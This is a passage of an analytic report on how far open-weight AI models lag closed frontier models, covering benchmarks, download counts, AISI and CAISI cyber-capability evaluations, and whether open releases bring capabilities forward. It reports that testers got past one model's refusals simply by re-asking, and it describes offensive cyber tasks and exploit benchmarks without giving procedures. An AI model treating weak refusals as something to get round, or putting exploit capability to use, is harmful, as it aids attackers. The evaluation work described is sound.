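| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (which of two answers people prefer) | 12.4 months |

Three of the four results are close together, but they are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena is the most independent measure and shows the longest lag. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

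The size limit also depends on the assumed text length. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which would raise the memory for working text to about 15 gibibytes and reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 could hold from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. But users can fit larger models by compressing them further or moving part of the model off the card, if they accept worse or slower answers.

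Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the study that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning and people's preferences between answers, and provide little information about tasks in which a model has to operate a computer for hours. Availability is also limited by hardware, since not everyone owns a $2,500 graphics card.

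Epoch AI's list of its own work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, includes newer comparisons of open and closed models but no update of the consumer-hardware study. More recent evidence is thin. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release, but he relied on a single programming test. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already some months behind the closed frontier when Z.ai released it, so the forecast implies that consumer hardware lags that frontier by well over a year. The forecast is one practitioner's guess, but it suggests that the 2025 estimate may be too short for the kind of work Hugging Face gave GLM-5.2.

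### Counting downloads

Counts of downloads and derivatives (models that users have built from a published one) are the most direct public evidence of how widely people use open weights. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba said its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

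Counts of a model's derivatives depend on the counting rule. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen. A year earlier, AI Frontiers gave 160,000 for Qwen and 140,000 for Llama, yet Hugging Face's 2026 figures imply only about 32,000 for Llama. Llama is unlikely to have lost three quarters of its derivatives in a year, so the sources must be using different counting rules. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for instance, counts a derivative only if its page names the original model and people have downloaded it more than five times, and excludes copies that only repackage a model for local use.

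Growth figures are more reliable when they use a single counting rule. Hugging Face found 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, for a total of about 40,000. People are adapting these models on a large scale, though a derivative can be anything from a specialised medical model to a compressed copy.

Download counts are an even weaker measure of how many people have gained an advanced capability. Among models that state their size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion for only about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. The small models mostly do simpler jobs than the ones at issue in debates about the frontier. One user may also download the same file many times, often automatically. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) notes that coding agents have become a source of traffic.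 *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal data to remove duplicates, but a person who downloads a model may still never use it. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) notes that a model can attract many downloads without appearing in any public application.

Download counts can also be too low. A hosting company may download K3 once and serve thousands of customers, and Hugging Face can't count copies that people share elsewhere. Based on such figures, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described adoption of models from Z.ai and Moonshot as quite limited at the start of 2026. Hugging Face's investigation in July would have needed only one copy of GLM-5.2.

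## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The worked example assumed that the company published its weights four months after capability X first existed, which measurements of real models suggest is reasonable. The open–closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it, and most estimates for 2026 fall between three and ten months. The matching model usually comes from a different developer, as it did when Birch caught up with Alder. The estimates vary partly because open-weight models are further behind at some tasks than at others, and partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

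### Months and points

Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The units mean little by themselves. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, so the frontier took a little under fourteen months to rise 20 points.

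A gap in points is the difference between a closed model's score and an open-weight model's score on the same date. A lag in months is the time between closed models reaching a score and open-weight models reaching the same score. On a graph of scores over time, the gap is the vertical distance between the closed and open-weight lines, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The first closed model in Epoch AI's May 2026 table with at least that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days (about five months) before Kimi K2.6. The best closed model available in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, which was 6.1 points more than Kimi K2.6.

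The table follows Kimi K2.6 for the five weeks after its release.

| Date in 2026 | Best closed model in the table | Kimi K2.6's gap in points | Kimi K2.6's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 | 5.0 months |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 | 5.1 months |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 | 6.3 months |

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, the gap grew by 1.6 points, but the lag was only three days longer than at Kimi's release. Over the next five weeks the lag grew by more than a month, although neither model had changed. Months are therefore the better unit for questions about timing, such as how long a capability remains available only through closed services, while points are better for judging how different two models are today.

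### From one case to an average

Epoch AI's average lag for 1 January to 28 May 2026 is four months, shorter than Kimi K2.6's lag on any day in the table. This is mainly because the average uses a more generous rule for what counts as catching up.

ECI scores are uncertain because a model might have scored differently on a different selection of tests. Epoch AI estimates this uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculating every model's score for each sample. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Kimi K2.6's plausible range ran from 148.4 to 159.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 150.8 to 161.4. Because these ranges overlap so much, Kimi could count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag would then be measured from a later and stronger closed model. Requiring an open-weight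 model to score higher outright raises the average lag from four months to six.

The average also covers every day in the period, whereas a single case usually gives the lag on the day of a release. Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's previous model, scored 148.2 when it came out on 27 January. GPT-5, which scored higher, had been out since the previous August, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.5 started nearly six months behind. By 19 April it was more than eight months behind, and the next day Kimi K2.6 reduced the lag to five months. A lag quoted on the day of an open release is therefore close to the shortest it will be until the next open release.

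Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the four-month lag is best read as a low estimate. The generous rule explains part of the mismatch, since it affects the lag but not the gap in points.

### Whether the lag is growing

The October 2025 study by Epoch AI covered January 2023 to October 2025 and reported a headline lag of three months. Its detailed calculation gave a lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a score gap of 7 points (0 to 14). The study averaged the lag over the range of scores that both closed and open-weight models had reached, rather than over days. It also allowed for uncertainty in the scores, so that DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months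 even though it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the method changed and four months lies well inside the earlier interval. The lag has also varied widely around its long-run average. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically tied with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

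Other researchers disagree about the direction of the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines several tests. It finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. Ihle (2026) compares 17 benchmarks and finds nearly the reverse, with the lag shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and growing since then. V3 and R1 came out only a month apart, yet a trend that starts from one of them depends heavily on which one is chosen. The evidence therefore does not establish whether open-weight models are catching up or falling further behind.

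Mozilla claims that open-weight models are quickly catching up with closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes the September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report. The report uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted trends are weak evidence for that projection, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

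In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag of "open-weight models" normally means the lag of the best one, but a prominent new release from a large company can trail the frontier by much longer, as Ergo did.

Most of these comparisons use models running on a provider's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below it. The gap is therefore larger than usually reported for people who need to run a model on their own machines.

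### Seventy cyber tasks and a simulated network

The most detailed study of a single field comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested AI models' cyber capabilities since 2023. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need:

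| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could include older models. When it ran the full set with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

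A model that can carry out individual steps of an attack may be unable to combine them. AISI therefore also used "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The range it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

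On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was slightly less than seven months older. It followed the same path as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. The network had no defenders responding to the attack, so the results do not show that any of these models could break into a well-protected company.

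Taking both parts together, AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have narrowed, but the ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models. AISI warns that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026 those models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, before those jumps, so the study contains no example of an open-weight model catching up after jumps that large.

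The open-weight models were also cheaper to use.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the simulated network | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same run | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

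These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, and the cost for someone with their own chips would also differ. Even so, a user could try a task more than 40 times with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. When success is easy to check, repeated attempts can make up for some of a model's unreliability, which affects how widely a capability spreads among people with small budgets.

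The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Such weak safeguards are one reason AISI measures the lag. The lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare before people whom no developer can monitor or refuse have the same capability. By AISI's figures, defenders have only a few months.

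Two other estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities agree fairly well. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks found a lag of about 5.7 months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of the ECI and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities but was well behind it at exploiting them, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

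Open-weight models show a similar lag on a very different task. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that they were about seven months behind the frontier at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The test used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, but few developers are likely to have trained their models for it.

### One model, several lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 at almost the same time as AISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

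CAISI combined its tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method estimates a capability level, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task, by finding the values that best fit all the results. The probability that model i succeeds at task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. On CAISI's graphs, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points above it solves about 91%. This weights hard and easy tasks more sensibly than a simple average of test scores. It still assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a strong assumption for a model that is better at some subjects than others.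 CAISI reduced the problem by calculating cyber capabilities separately.

The table collects the results for GLM-5.2, with lags calculated from release dates. It includes Z.ai's own claim about coding, which CAISI quotes.

| Measurement | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
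| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, cyber capabilities | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

The longest lag in the table is more than three times the shortest, though all describe the same set of weights. The British and American institutes agree on cyber tasks, which is reassuring because they used different ones. As expected, the developer's own claim is the most favorable.

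For software engineering, CAISI checked the claim with PortBench, an unpublished test it wrote itself. Models rewrite a program in another language, and CAISI counts how many hidden checks the new version passes. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than Opus 4.6, which is older than the models Z.ai had named.

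### Why private tests show a longer lag

GLM-5.2 was much closer to its rivals on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering. It scored 75.3% in CAISI's tests, against 81.0% for GPT-5.5, a gap of about 6 percentage points compared with 36 on the private test.

A developer can train a model on the questions in a public test, either on purpose or because the training data happens to contain them. It can also pick the version of a model that scores best. Both practices raise the score by more than they improve the model. Interconnects suspects that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed American ones do, in order to be seen as close behind. It also says that open-weight models are very far behind on two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but that it would be wrong to dismiss the Chinese models' success as mere overfitting.

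Ihle and a co-author measured this effect across 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. They set a series of thresholds for each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed each one. The lag is now 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. To keep private test questions from developers, testers often run Chinese open-weight models on a third-party host. An unnoticed fault in that host's software can make a model perform worse, which would lengthen the lag mainly on private tests. Some private tests may also favour closed developers, who have had partial access to the material in at least two of them. The private and public tests also cover different tasks, and all three reasoning tests are private.

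CAISI's PortBench result avoids the hosting problem because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the set-up worked. The model still did badly on the private test. This supports the view that public tests understate the lag, but PortBench is only one test, and strong models score so close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified that the differences between them look small.

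Epoch AI lists this problem as a reason its four-month estimate may be too short. Ihle's figures suggest a correction of several months. The lag may be even longer on real work, since closed developers have more business customers and can learn from how those customers use their models.

### How well each model has been tested

A test can also make an open-weight model look worse than it is if elicitation is poor. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by choosing good instructions or giving it more time. CAISI used a short instruction from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 how to format answers to mathematics questions. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The closed models in CAISI's table all scored at least 95% on those tests, so a drop of that size would have made GLM-5.2 look clearly behind them instead of tied.

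The number of tokens a model may use matters even more. In the Lyptus study that The Decoder describes, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million let it handle attacks that take a human 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours. The study found that this time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were worth about ten months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the open–closed lag. A larger budget would presumably help open-weight models too, so it affects the lag only if one kind of model makes better use of it. AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly.

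Tests also tend to measure what a closed model can do rather than what its customers get. CAISI ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to measure capability, but a customer who uses the public version for cyber work may get much less, as Hugging Face's security team found in July.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

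All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed developer makes a model available to testers or the public. Since the frontier includes unreleased models, the lag should be measured from an earlier date. If Cedar uses its model in-house for three months before selling access, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the launch, the true lag is seven months, but the published figure would be four.

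Epoch AI says its estimate may also be too short because closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi accepts a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 only when counting from public release and ignoring models in Mythos Preview's class. He also sets aside his belief that Z.ai copied some of the model's abilities from Claude by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which can shorten the lag. The size of the gap depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. In CAISI's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

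Open-weight developers also have their models for a while before they publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The publication date is the right one for measuring how long people wait for weights they can download, but finding out which developer had a capability first requires comparing the dates on which the two models began to work.

The headline estimate of a four-month lag needs several corrections, some better supported than others. Models that developers keep secret certainly lengthen the lag, by an amount that depends on each developer's habits. The lag is also several months longer on private tests, though faulty hosting may explain part of the difference. Better elicitation might shorten it, but AISI expects only a slight effect. A realistic estimate of the lag in general capabilities in 2026 is therefore about five to ten months.

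### What follows for acceleration

An open-weight model that trails a closed one at a task is in Birch's position. Its release may give many more people the capability, but it does not directly contribute to acceleration for that task at that level of reliability.

This conclusion depends only on which of the two models reached the capability first, not on an accurate estimate of the lag. It would be stronger if a closed model unknown to outsiders had reached the capability even earlier. The main risk is that a test underrates the open-weight model so badly that it gets the order wrong. For the best general models, the test would have to overstate the lag by at least several months to do that.

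But it does need a measurement of the specific task. An average lag of four months on the ECI doesn't show that open-weight models trail on every task in the index, let alone on tasks it leaves out. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on DeepSWE doesn't rule out that the model was first at some kinds of software engineering.

How much a particular release widened access depends on when the next open-weight model would have arrived, so the lag behind the frontier doesn't measure it. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and DeepSeek published V4-Pro four days later. On the Artificial Analysis index, V4-Pro scored higher than every earlier open-weight model that yaroslavvb tracked. By that measure, if Moonshot had published nothing, anyone who could run either model would have waited less than a week for one at least as capable, even though both models were months behind the closed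 frontier.

A trailing model can still make a future capability arrive sooner if someone studying it finds a training method that the leading developer has missed. A half-year lag makes this less likely, because the leading developer has had time to make many of the same discoveries.

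## How an open release can bring new capabilities forward

An open release can bring a new capability forward in four ways. The model may be the first to have the capability, outside researchers may find improvements by studying its weights, rivals may respond by moving faster, and AI researchers may use the model as a tool or starting point. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much time a release has saved in any of these ways. The case for each rests on documents, dates and test scores.

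### An open model that gets there first

If an open-weight model is the first to do a task, training it advanced the frontier directly, as in Dunmore's case. Showing that it was first would require a test in which the open model reached a stated level of reliability and every closed model fell short. Outsiders can't test models that laboratories keep to themselves, so in practice the best evidence is a clear lead over all the models on sale.

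GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, looked like a candidate. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it only through post-training, mostly by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities. The table gives the main cyber results from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

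| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turning real vulnerabilities into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 leads only on CyberGym, and only just. The test has 1,507 tasks, so a lead of 0.7 percentage points over Fable 5 is about eleven tasks, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 through them once. For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error is

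√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is about 0.9 percentage points here. A lead smaller than that is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was better. An August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 83.3%, which puts models from four companies within 1.2 points of each other.

Sources also disagree about which closed model GLM-5.3 beat. eWeek and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attribute the 83.8% and 78.0% scores to Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts. Z.ai's card lists these scores under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". "Fallback" probably means that another model answered when Fable 5's safeguards stopped a request. If so, Anthropic's model might have scored higher on CyberGym with those safeguards off.

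Closed models were clearly first at exploiting vulnerabilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, call the company's Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. GLM-5.3 therefore reached roughly the same level four to five months later.

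Anthropic has an interest in being first and in drawing attention to the dangers of open rivals, but other testers place GLM-5.3 further behind. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, so the comparison is only approximate. Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits to be more than double its predecessor's. This supports Z.ai's account of the improvement but does not show who was first.

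Irregular's tests also cast some doubt on high scores for finding known flaws. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities in open-source code, code the model reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. CyberGym also uses known vulnerabilities, so memory may have helped there, though it could have helped the closed models just as much.

A less publicised row of Z.ai's table is a better candidate for a record. It shows results from GDPval-AA v2, which compares models on professional work from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis ran the test independently of Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 1769, and Fable 5 came second with 1743. The scores work like chess ratings, so a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. But the table leaves out Claude Opus 5, which was already on sale and beat GLM-5.3 by 63 points to 60 on Artificial Analysis'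 overall index. GLM-5.3 may have been first at some of this work, but a slight lead in an incomplete table isn't enough to establish that.

An open-weight model can be the first to demonstrate a capability publicly without being the first to have it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers may choose an open-weight model for such work because it refuses less or because they can control where it runs. A closed model might have been able to do the same thing months earlier without anyone publishing the result.

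Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, so that it could test and strengthen the safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime. The weights appeared on 28 August according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), though noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August. If GLM-5.3 was the first model to have some capability, that capability already existed by 14 August, and the delay affected only when other people could download the model.

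Even if GLM-5.3 did set a record on CyberGym, its release may have brought the capability forward by only a few weeks, since two closed models were already less than a point behind.

### What outside researchers find in the weights

Outside research can also advance the frontier, but only if someone finds an improvement by working on published weights, the improvement works on much larger models, and a leading developer adopts it before finding the same thing itself. The best evidence would be a developer's own account of where its methods came from. Leading developers publish few such accounts, so adoption could be common without outsiders knowing.

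In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models and a partial description of their design. The models handle long texts using YaRN, a method that Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues developed in 2023 by experimenting on Meta's Llama models.

The method solves a problem with how many language models represent word order. These models encode a token's position as a set of rotations, and they work badly at positions beyond those in their training texts. In June 2023, an independent developer known as kaiokendev found that compressing the positions into the familiar range helps. If a model trained on texts of L tokens has to read a text of L′ tokens, the method replaces position m with

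m × L / L′

Compressing all the rotations that encode position equally makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart. YaRN reduces this problem by compressing some rotations more than others. With a little fine-tuning, it extended Llama 2's context window from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000.

The gpt-oss models also have a feature that OpenAI likens to "attention sinks", a pattern that Xiao and colleagues identified in 2023 by studying the internals of several open models.

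Outside discoveries clearly reached one of the leading laboratories, but it is doubtful that they brought a capability forward. Anthropic offered a model that could read 100,000 tokens in May 2023, the month before kaiokendev's discovery. Researchers at Meta were working on the same compression method and published it that June, so other developers would have learned of it anyway. The gpt-oss models were also weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the closed models use YaRN.

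Image generation offers a stronger case. Stable Diffusion wasn't the best image generator available when Stability AI published its weights in 2022, but outsiders built many techniques on it. In February 2023, researchers at Stanford released ControlNet, which lets a user fix the pose or outline of a figure. It works by freezing the original network and training a copy of part of it alongside, which is impossible without the weights. Within a week, researchers at Tencent published a similar method, also built on Stable Diffusion. If neither group had existed, someone else would probably have done it soon. But both groups needed weights, so publishing Stable Diffusion plausibly brought this kind of control forward. Nobody outside the closed developers knows whether those developers already had something equivalent.

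People disagree about whether the same thing happens with language models. Those who think it does argue that a shared model lets thousands of people try things no single company would pay for. A Google engineer made a version of this argument in an internal memo that leaked in May 2023. The engineer wrote that after Meta's first Llama weights spread online, outsiders were quickly solving problems Google was still struggling with, and that Google should learn from them.

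Sceptics accept that outsiders invent a great deal but think the effect on the best models is close to zero. Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, is popular among people who can't afford to train their own, but a large laboratory may get more from training a better model. New ways of organising agents often need only an API, so their inventors would have found them without open weights.

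Optimists and sceptics disagree partly about whether discoveries on small models carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give the optimists some support, since most of the improvements tested saved a similar fraction of compute at every model size tried. The two sides also disagree about whether laboratories would have made the discoveries anyway. The long-text case supports the sceptics here, because Meta's own staff found the method at almost the same time.

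Even a large improvement to one component may save little time overall. GLM-5.2 uses a design from DeepSeek in which a small component, the indexer, selects which earlier tokens the model takes into account. Z.ai's version reuses each selection across four layers. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that this cuts the operations per token by a factor of 2.9 when the text is a million tokens long.

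Suppose a leading closed developer copied this idea and it helped with a tenth of the company's training compute, since most training texts are far shorter. The total compute needed would fall to

0.9 + 0.1 / 2.9 ≈ 0.93

of what it was, an efficiency gain of about 7%. In the worked example, where training efficiency triples each year, a 7% gain brings capability Y forward by about three weeks. It saves nothing if the developer already has an equally good method, or would have found one before it trained the model with Y. The one-tenth share is invented, but the calculation shows why a striking saving in a technical report may hardly affect the date of the next capability.

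### Rivals that move faster

A release can also change what rivals do without teaching them anything. Suppose Cedar finishes a model in March and plans to start selling it in June. Birch publishes a competing model in April, and Cedar responds by selling its own in May. Customers get the capability a month sooner, but it had existed since March. If Cedar instead moved staff and chips to its next model and finished that in September rather than November, it would have brought a new capability forward by two months. Outsiders see only launch dates, which are consistent with either response. Clear evidence would have to come from inside the company, such as a training schedule that managers changed because of the release.

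DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known test of this idea. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a technical report on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 reasons at length before it answers, and Epoch AI describes it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had launched the full version of o1 the previous month, so R1 diffused an existing capability. A week after R1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it on X and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

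The dates show how hard it is to find an effect on development.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3 and the smaller o3-mini |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman says o3-mini is ready and will launch in about two weeks |
| 20 January | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| 27 January | Altman promises to bring some releases forward |
| 31 January | OpenAI launches o3-mini |
| 12 February | Altman says OpenAI will not launch o3 as a separate model |
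| 16 April | OpenAI launches o3 as a separate model after all |

OpenAI launched o3-mini on the schedule Altman had given before R1 appeared. It had shown test results for o3 a month before R1, but did not release the model until April. Altman's promise of earlier releases may have brought other launches forward by days or weeks, but he was talking about products. In the same series of posts, he said OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its existing research plans. He would have had reason to sound unconcerned in public, so this is only modest evidence that the plans stayed the same.

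OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The technical report therefore contained little about the general method that was new to OpenAI.

R1 could have mattered more to companies that were behind OpenAI. But Google had already released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. Anthropic launched its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1. Five weeks is very little time to develop and test a leading model, so Anthropic had almost certainly started before R1 came out. In an essay at the end of January, Dario Amodei wrote that companies were working very quickly to expand the training behind reasoning models because small amounts of spending still produced large gains. Those gains gave every developer a reason to hurry, whether or not DeepSeek published anything.

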